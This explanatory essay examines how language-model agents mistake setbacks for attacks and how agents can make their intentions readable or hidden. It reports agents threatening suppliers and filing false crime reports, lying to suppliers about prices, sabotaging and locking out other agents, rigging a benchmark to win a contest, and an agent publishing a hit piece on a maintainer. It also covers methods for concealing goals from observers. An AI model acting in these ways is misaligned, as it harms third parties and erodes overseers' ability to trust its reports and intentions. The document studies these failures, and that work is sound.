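No player in this game has a motive to harm another, and Maini and colleagues did not ask the models whom they blamed for a bad total. Still, each player sees an erratic result that its own changes helped to cause, and a suspicious player could easily blame the others for it. The researchers trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, by rewarding it for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason, and it began to change its number less often. Because the training never rewarded a change, it could also teach a model to keep its number when it should change it.

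## Language-model agents that treated setbacks as attacks

In a game, each player can see what the other did. An agent at work has to find out what happened before it can ask why, and a mistake at that stage can lead it to accuse someone even if it isn't especially prone to suspecting people. Three well-documented cases, two simulated and one real, show how agents went from a setback to a threat or an attack.

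### The delivery that had not arrived yet

The vending-machine agent described at the start was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. It quarreled with the supplier in one of the five runs that Backlund and Petersson gave each model. An agent in their simulation pays a $2 daily fee and instructs a helper program to stock the machine.

After placing an order, the agent received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. The goods could arrive later in the day, but many agents assumed they had arrived as soon as that date came. When an agent told its helper to stock the machine in the morning, before the goods were there, the helper reported an error. Backlund and Petersson found that breakdowns usually began this way, in both strong and weak models.

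The missing goods were almost no evidence of whether the supplier was honest. If 2% of suppliers cheat and honest deliveries always come in the afternoon, the goods are missing in the morning whether or not the supplier is honest, so the probability of fraud stays at 2%. Checking again the next day, which Haiku never did, would have been far more useful. If 1% of honest deliveries are still missing by then, missing goods raise the probability of fraud to 67%, while goods on the shelf lower it to zero.

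Haiku threatened the supplier daily, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually only one second. In one of the one-second ultimatums, it demanded $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of machine fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. Haiku would have owed the fees anyway, and it could have earned them back by selling the goods in its storeroom. It later raised the claim to $54,520.50 and planned a press campaign against the supplier.

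Haiku was wrong about what had happened and about the supplier's motive. If the supplier had kept the money, a refund would have been a fair demand, but the $30,500 would still have been excessive, at 112 times the value of the order.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, had the highest average score in the test, but its shortest run ended in a report to the FBI. It too wrongly treated its orders as delivered, and it failed to identify why the machine stayed empty. It also applied the wrong rule for business failure, using ten days without sales instead of ten days without paying the fee. It searched for a nonexistent support team and then declared the business closed.

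The announcement had no effect in the simulation, so the $2 daily fee continued. Sonnet took this for theft from a closed account and addressed a report of an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It counted $24 as stolen, which was twelve days' fees, and another $476 as "under attack". When an automatic message reminded it to carry on with its task, it listed the reminder as potential criminal activity too. Unlike Haiku, which had accused a real supplier, Sonnet inferred a thief from an ordinary charge.

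The same false belief about a delivery didn't always lead to an accusation. In one run, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, looked for someone who could solve the problem and later stopped using its tools correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, writing that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared that it had failed, but it eventually noticed that an email about the delivery was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, concluded that the goods had arrived, and went back to selling. Five runs per model are too few to tell which models were most inclined to accuse someone.

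Running out of memory is a poor explanation for these failures. Haiku's runs stopped making sales after eight days on average, long before its memory filled up on about day 32. Across nine models, the two dates were only weakly correlated (0.17).

### Later models and too much trust

Suspicion is more reasonable in the second version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, because an agent whose goods fail to arrive may have been defrauded. The test includes late deliveries, suppliers that overcharge or use bait-and-switch tactics, trusted suppliers that go out of business, and customers who demand refunds.

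The best models cope well with this. They use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, whereas in the first version, every model on average eventually stopped selling. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,515. The ranking measures money, not false accusations, so it shows only that such breakdowns no longer ruin the best models' businesses.

Some later models trusted suppliers too much. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". The model paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to be out of business. It also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

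The same model can be both too trusting and too suspicious. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office, with Andon Labs' staff restocking the shelves. Employees talked the model into giving them many discounts and even a free tungsten cube. Yet it quickly became suspicious of Andon Labs because of a conversation about restocking that it had invented, with someone called Sarah at the company. When a real employee pointed out that the conversation had never happened, the model replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service.

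Here the agent had invented the conversation with Sarah itself, so a truthful correction looked like a reason for distrust. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, which would explain the discounts but not the quarrel. The next day, the model became confused about whether it was a person. It recovered after inventing a meeting at which someone gave it a harmless explanation, that the confusion was an April Fool's joke.

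Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes separate tests of gullibility and excessive doubt. In the gullibility test, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent that a scout might lie. Because the reports overlap, the lies eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. As the lying rate rose, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

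In the other test, four agents must choose between two options. The facts they all know favor the wrong one, and each decisive fact is known to only one agent. To choose correctly, the group has to believe a member who contradicts the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Some groups may have failed because nobody mentioned a decisive fact, so the test does not measure distrust alone.

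Anthropic warns that simply making models more skeptical would fix one problem and worsen the other, which is true if only the decision threshold changes. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model that better judges whom to believe can make fewer errors of both kinds.

By September 2026, suppliers had more reason to distrust the models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, took the prices it had paid, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts.

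Andon Labs also had to judge intent, because models often misremember prices. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids counting memory errors as lies, but it misses lies about prices the model can no longer see unless the reasoning reveals them.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, suspected that it was being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, it thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and customers' complaints were test questions. It also suspected that its trading partners were fake, and it recalled details of the simulation from the published paper. It was largely right, since the designers had written bankruptcies and refund demands into the test.

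Being right did not help Fable 5.2 run the business. It ranked 12th because it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which meant it missed out on wholesale prices. Its suspicion may not be the main reason for the poor result, because Andon Labs reports that an earlier version, Fable 5.1, also did poorly, averaging $5,422.

### Three agents and one program

The suppliers that Haiku and Sonnet 3.7 blamed had done nothing to them. In another Anthropic experiment, based on behavior the company had seen in real use, the agents did interfere with one another. Researchers told three copies of a model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. The copies had to share one machine, and at first none of them knew about the others. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

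All the models soon assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They used increasingly aggressive methods to shut down one another's programs, block one another's access and disguise their own work. Each agent was following a user's instructions. The instructions conflicted, but no agent had started with a hostile goal.

An agent that considers only accidents and sabotage can easily mistake a colleague with conflicting instructions for a saboteur. Suppose something keeps undoing the agent's work within minutes. Before seeing this pattern, the agent would have attributed any interference to faulty automation with 60% probability, to a colleague with conflicting instructions with 35%, and to a saboteur with 5%. Suppose also that faulty automation would produce the pattern 5% of the time, while a colleague or a saboteur would each produce it 90% of the time. The probability of a colleague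 is then 81%, and the probability of a saboteur is 12%. If the agent never considers conflicting instructions, the probability of a saboteur rises to 60%.

As with the clumsy agent and the schemer described earlier, more of the same evidence wouldn't help an agent tell a colleague from a saboteur. Once the agents retaliated, their belief that others were obstructing them on purpose became true. An agent that found a disguised program at that stage had good evidence of deliberate sabotage, but not of who had started the conflict or why.

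Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. The agents reached a truce in 98% of Mythos 5's runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

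In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologized in shared files or notes attached to their code, removed the harmful programs and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," before admitting that it had behaved badly itself. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals.

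This is plausible, but the percentages describe how runs ended, not what the agents believed. An agent that ended in a truce may have misread the others at first. In some runs, Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, locked the other agents out, then reversed this and made peace. An agent can also consider attacking others without thinking they are malicious. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access while noting that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

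A truce may also fail to give users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favor Rust. That agent won, and the other agents gave up the work their users had asked for.

The experiment lacks a control in which the interference is accidental. For example, a faulty scheduled job could keep restoring the old program with no other agent on the machine. If the models still blamed a saboteur, that would be much stronger evidence of a hostile bias. Their suspicion in the original experiment would seem more understandable if they found the faulty job and fixed it, since other agents did cause the original interference. A version with a real saboteur would also be useful, because a 98% truce rate would be worrying if Mythos 5 also made peace with an attacker.

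Anthropic already has a suitable setting for the accidental version. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They checked it up to 30 times a second to get their jobs through, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests while the system accepted 117 jobs. To an agent waiting its turn, these requests could easily look like an attack meant to block the system. Researchers could ask each agent why it thought its jobs were failing.

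### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had declined its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints Shambaugh's first account, explains that poor AI-written contributions had become a burden on the project, so its maintainers required a human in the loop who could show they understood any new code.

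MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own through a computer. The agent submitted a change that it said made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the submission, commenting that the task was for human contributors.

The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and alleged that the maintainer was motivated by prejudice against AI, fear that AI would make his own work worthless, insecurity, and a wish to protect a "little fiefdom". A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described how the agent had met an "obstacle", researched Shambaugh's past contributions and launched a "counterattack", all within two hours.

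The agent was right that Shambaugh had closed the submission because of who sent it, without a technical review, but it was wrong about his motive. It accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a change of his that gave only a 25% speedup. But a maintainer who was just applying the policy would have the same record, so this isn't evidence that he acted out of insecurity or fear. Shambaugh also says that the post ignored the context and presented invented details as facts.

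The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, published the operator's account in a follow-up post under the same title. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually sent it replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. In one clause of the statement, the operator admits telling the agent what to say, but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. When criticism came in, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

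The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to "stand down" or let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. An agent that reads this at the start of every session may expect bullying before it interacts with anyone, like an observer whose prior for hostility is too high. The file also told the agent not to be an asshole, so it did not amount to an order to attack. It is unclear who wrote each line, because the agent could edit the file and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

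How much the agent did on its own is uncertain too. Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could by hand |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions, and waited days to come forward |
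| A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people often pose as agents online |

An earlier post on The Shamblog found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but the operator could still have told it to write the attack.

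Outsiders were more cautious. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media concluded in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that nobody could tell from public information whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. In a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this alone, but that an operator could also get one to do it with very little effort.

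Even if nobody directed the agent, it may not have believed its own accusations. Accusing a maintainer of prejudice puts pressure on that person whether or not the accuser believes the accusation, and the agent listed "research is weaponizable" among the lessons in its second post. The agent may also have been imitating the many online quarrels in its training data. It published an apology within the same 59 hours, so any belief it had about Shambaugh may not have lasted long.

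In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call the incident a real-world warning sign and write that the agent attacked Shambaugh to force a reversal of the decision. On the closed submission, the agent posted a link to its attack, which fits that aim, but it would probably have done the same for revenge. Researchers, like the agents they study, have to infer intent from a few actions.

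### How much one run can prove

Haiku's emails show that a language model can go from a late delivery to a legal threat when nobody has wronged it, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. If Haiku did it in one of its five runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from 4% to 62%. For Mythos 5's truces, which occurred in 98% of 120 runs, the interval is only about 94% to 99.5%.

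Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in their own simulations of agents at work. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behavior recurs but too few to rank the models. A behavior that never appears in 20 runs could have a true rate as high as 16%.

These intervals account for chance variation but not for how the researchers chose what to test or report. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to some of the models, so another model's low rate may mean only that they had not found a scenario that would make it fail. Backlund and Petersson picked Haiku's transcript because it was among the clearest and most worrying.

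Selection bias is even stronger for public incidents, because an agent that moves on after its contribution is declined doesn't make the news. By February 2026, people had installed OpenClaw on hundreds of thousands of computers, and nobody knows how many of its agents reacted that way.

Researchers can rerun a simulation with one detail changed. For example, they could tell Haiku that deliveries arrive in the afternoon, to test whether the timing of the delivery caused the accusation. Nobody can do this properly for MJ Rathbun, because its operator switched between models from several companies, its personality file may have changed, and Shambaugh has no record of the agent's activity beyond what it did in public.

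## Making intentions easier to read

Ambiguous evidence limits how well an observer can infer an agent's intentions, but the agent can often make that evidence clearer. The dot in the maze experiments did this by passing up a shortcut to a different goal.

### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable behavior from legible behavior. Behavior is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and correctly. A robot that reaches straight for a cup moves predictably, but if a bottle stands next to the cup, an observer can't tell from the first half of the movement which object the robot is reaching for.

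Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, measure legibility by assuming that the observer uses inverse planning. Let V_G(q) be the cost of the cheapest movement from position q to goal G. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, then

P(G | path to q) ∝ exp[V_G(start) − V_G(q)]

so a goal becomes more probable as the hand makes progress toward it. The cost of the path so far drops out because it is the same for every goal. The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability of the true goal G*, weighted toward the early moments:

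legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

where T is the duration of the movement.

Suppose the cup and the bottle are both 40 cm ahead of the hand, the cup 10 cm to the right and the bottle 10 cm to the left. If the observer assumes that the effort of a movement grows with the square of its length, the odds that the hand is reaching for the cup rather than the bottle depend only on how far it has moved sideways. Suppose these odds triple with every 5 cm the hand moves to the right. The table compares a straight reach with one that swings wide of the bottle.

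| Share of time elapsed | Weight | Straight reach: distance right | Probability of "cup" | Wide reach: distance right | Probability of "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 cm | 50% | 0 cm | 50% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 2.5 cm | 63% | 10 cm | 90% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 5 cm | 75% | 15 cm | 96% |
| 3/4 | 1 | 7.5 cm | 84% | 15 cm | 96% |

The weighted average is 0.62 for the straight reach and 0.76 for the wide one, which is about 5 cm longer.

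Swinging 30 cm to the right would raise the probability to 99.9%, and the formula sets no limit on such exaggeration. A real person might conclude that the robot was broken or had a different goal. The formula leaves out those explanations, so its hypothesis set is misspecified. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the movement can depart from what people expect.

### Do people read it correctly?

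An experiment tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot and a human. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object the character was reaching for. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they were given. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small, with the type of movement explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

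One reason may be that people disagreed about what a normal movement looks like. An agent can't exaggerate usefully if it doesn't know what its observer considers normal. When other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations, the straight reach did better for the dot and the human but not for the robot. The researchers then asked five more people how the robot would reach, and all five answered differently. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

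A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the cap on the dot's movement. Legibility rose with the cap up to a middle value and then leveled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the moderately exaggerated version guessed the goal correctly more often, and more confidently, than those who saw the straight path or the most exaggerated one. The most exaggerated path also made people more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

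*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) moved from videos to a physical task that people shared with a robot. Predictable and legible motion improved performance and made collaboration more fluent, and people reported more trust and comfort. Trust is a less direct measure of whether people understand a robot's intentions than correct guesses are, because people may also trust a robot they have misread.

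### Planning with an observer in mind

The same idea applies to any sequence of actions. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, give a planner a list of what the observer might believe about the agent, a rule for how each action changes those beliefs, and a reward that depends on them. A self-driving car with such a planner might brake earlier than necessary to reassure a pedestrian. In another example, an agent has to stack lettered blocks to spell ARMS, but the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The most efficient first move, removing the S from its stack, would help spell either word. The most legible plan starts by putting R on A, which makes RAMS harder to spell.

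Miura and Zilberstein can also add the hypothesis that the agent is acting at random. A planner that avoids making that hypothesis more likely takes a smaller detour. This addresses excessive exaggeration more directly than a cap does, because it adds one of the missing explanations.

Such planning is PSPACE-complete even when the observer follows Bayes' rule, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that an agent can keep increasing legibility by taking detours that make its plan less efficient, so it almost always has to balance legibility against efficiency.

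More seriously, the same planner can deceive. If its reward depends on the observer inferring the wrong goal, it will produce convincing evidence for that goal. An observer who knows this may interpret a conspicuous step toward Y as a sign that the agent wants X. Legible behavior therefore helps most when the observer has little reason to expect deception.

### Learning to reveal or hide a goal

An agent can learn to be readable without a model of the observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to maximize

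expected reward + β·I(action; goal | state)

The second term is the mutual information between the agent's actions and its goal, which measures how much the actions reveal about the goal. If the agent acts the same way whatever its goal is, the term is zero and nobody can guess the goal from its actions better than chance. The agent learns to reveal its goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative.

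In a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners, the agent that revealed its intentions moved sideways at once, while the agent that hid them went up as far as it could before turning. A second agent that had to infer the goal by watching the first took about 30% longer to reach it when the first agent hid its intentions. Neither style lengthened the first agent's route.

Mutual information measures how much an observer who knows the agent's habits could work out about its goal. An agent that always stepped left before going right would reveal just as much to that observer, but would mislead a stranger. The second agent in the experiment had trained with the agent it was watching, so the result doesn't show how well a stranger would do. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) instead penalizes actions that would be likely under other goals, so its agent steers around rewards it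 isn't pursuing.

An agent whose intentions are easy to read can also help a rival. In another of Strouse and colleagues' games, each agent had to fetch a key before it could open the right door, and the rival watched the first agent and started closer to the doors. When the first agent took the shortest route, its choice of key revealed the door, and the rival beat or tied it almost every time. In about half of the training runs, agents trained to hide their goal learned to take a longer route to a master key that opened both doors. The rival then won or tied much less than half the time.

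In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested legibility in teams. Two agents had to collect six food items in a set order, and neither could pick up an item alone. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. On grids of up to eight by eight squares, the follower identified each item half a step to one step sooner when the leader was legible. On larger grids, it did so about 8 to 17 steps sooner. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes.

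The benefit shrank when two hunters chased seven prey. On a ten-by-ten grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps to catch them all, compared with 113 for other teams. On the two larger grids, there was no difference. Faria and colleagues suggest that transparency may give opponents time to organize, but the prey ran from the nearest hunters without trying to infer anyone's plan. A more likely cause is the time the leader lost by taking less direct routes.

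Both tests paired a legible leader with an ordinary follower. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead assumes that every agent acts legibly, which a designer can arrange within a team but not among strangers.

### Redesigning the setting

Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier than changing the agents. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route without revealing its goal, which they call the worst-case distinctiveness. In their example, airport passengers enter through one door and turn left for domestic flights or right for international ones. A passenger can walk four steps before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

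Keren and colleagues calculate the measure by having a planning program send two imaginary passengers to different gates, with a small discount for every step they take together. The discount keeps them together as long as possible but is too small to make a detour worthwhile. In the airport, any discount below one-sixth of a step works.

The method assumes everyone takes a shortest route. A lost domestic passenger who turns the wrong way at the barrier will look like an international passenger from the first step, so a guard who relies on the barrier may misread mistakes sooner. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* later extended the measure to agents that take inefficient routes on purpose or by mistake.

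Software designers can also make agents' intentions easier to read. When three agents fought over how to translate one program, a visible list of each agent's instructions might have prevented much of the conflict.

### Language models that announce their plans

Language-model agents can say what they intend to do, although what they say may be false. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* extends Miura and Zilberstein's approach to agents that use both actions and messages.

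In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models what every player in a one-round game, including the model itself, had announced it would do. The model then chose its action. The models broke their announced commitments in 56.6% of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had written the announcements, so the models may not have regarded them as their own.

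In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, and each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcements in a game where the group's reward depended on whichever member made the least effort, but it did so 62% of the time in a game where one player had to take a loss for everyone. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99%. In the games where agents departed from their announcements most often, over 90% of the departures were already in the private plan.

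Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hostile intent. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, so each can gain by ordering an expensive meal that the others help pay for. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs nearly as often but ordered expensive meals, and they earned 2.00 points each, compared with 2.99 for the Llama agents. An observer who treated every false announcement as an attempt to exploit the other diners would have misjudged the Llama agents.

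In mixed groups, Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap meals, but the other models did not keep to their announcements. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round while they earned 2.62. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, did not help. Claude and GPT-5.2 did learn to be honest with each other. By the fourth round they truthfully announced expensive meals, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they still did not cooperate, even though they knew what the others intended, and they earned only 2 points each.

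Agents can also break promises without intending to deceive. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they are unable to do. An agent might offer to check on an order tomorrow even though it won't remember the conversation by then, and its partner will see only that it didn't check.

### When a signal is credible

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. A message should change an observer's estimate of whether the sender is friendly only if friendly and hostile agents send it at different rates. If 95% of both say they come in peace, the observer learns nothing about a sender's intent from hearing it.

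A costly signal, which requires the sender to sacrifice something, can be more informative, but the sacrifice has to deter hostile agents more than friendly ones. Suppose that in the first-strike game, A will strike unless B reassures it. A peaceful B gets 3 points if the reassurance works and −2 if both strike, so it would sacrifice up to 5 points for a signal that A believes. An aggressor plans to strike either way. If a surprise attack on a waiting A is worth 2 points to the aggressor, it gains 4 by being trusted, so a signal that requires 4.5 points would deter it but not a peaceful B. If the attack is worth 4 points, the aggressor would sacrifice up to 6, more than a peaceful B would. A signal that requires the same sacrifice from every sender therefore doesn't deter the aggressors with the most to gain.

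A signal works better if only an attacker loses points by sending it. B could leave 7 points with a third party that returns them unless B strikes. A peaceful B loses nothing, while an attacking B forfeits 7 points to gain 6. If one peaceful move in ten comes out as a strike by accident, a peaceful B loses 0.7 points of the deposit on average. The third party also has to be honest and able to see what happened. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that mediators may have interests of their own.

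Even effort is a weak signal of a program's intent. A long, careful apology takes a person time, but a language model can write one in seconds. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI output can look competent and trustworthy without being accurate, so people have to check it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents give their reasons in a structured form that others can check with limited resources.

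Programs have an advantage over people because others may be able to read their code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different one. *Conditional Recall* notes that this doesn't work if a player can't fully inspect the code or if the owner can change it afterwards. Neural networks are especially hard to inspect, because a player can have all of a network's weights and still not understand what it will do.

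Checking actions is often more practical than checking intentions. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested language-model agents that hand over tasks with requirements. Putting the requirements in a structured format still left violations in 56% of cases, but using ordinary code to check decisions against them reduced this to 15%. The code blocked bad decisions but didn't improve the agents' first decisions, 65% of which broke a requirement. Digital signatures prevented others from altering the requirements in transit, but they can't show whether the sender means well.

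An agent that defects by accident can sometimes repair the damage without convincing its partner that it was an accident. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points. If the agent then cooperates while its partner retaliates once, it gets 0 instead of 3 in that round. An agent that faked accidents and made amends this way would lose a point each time, so the partner can resume cooperating without deciding whether the accident was real. The agents that reached truces through written notes did something similar when they removed their harmful programs, because the others could verify the removal. But an agent won't know to make amends if its partner has mistaken cooperation for defection.
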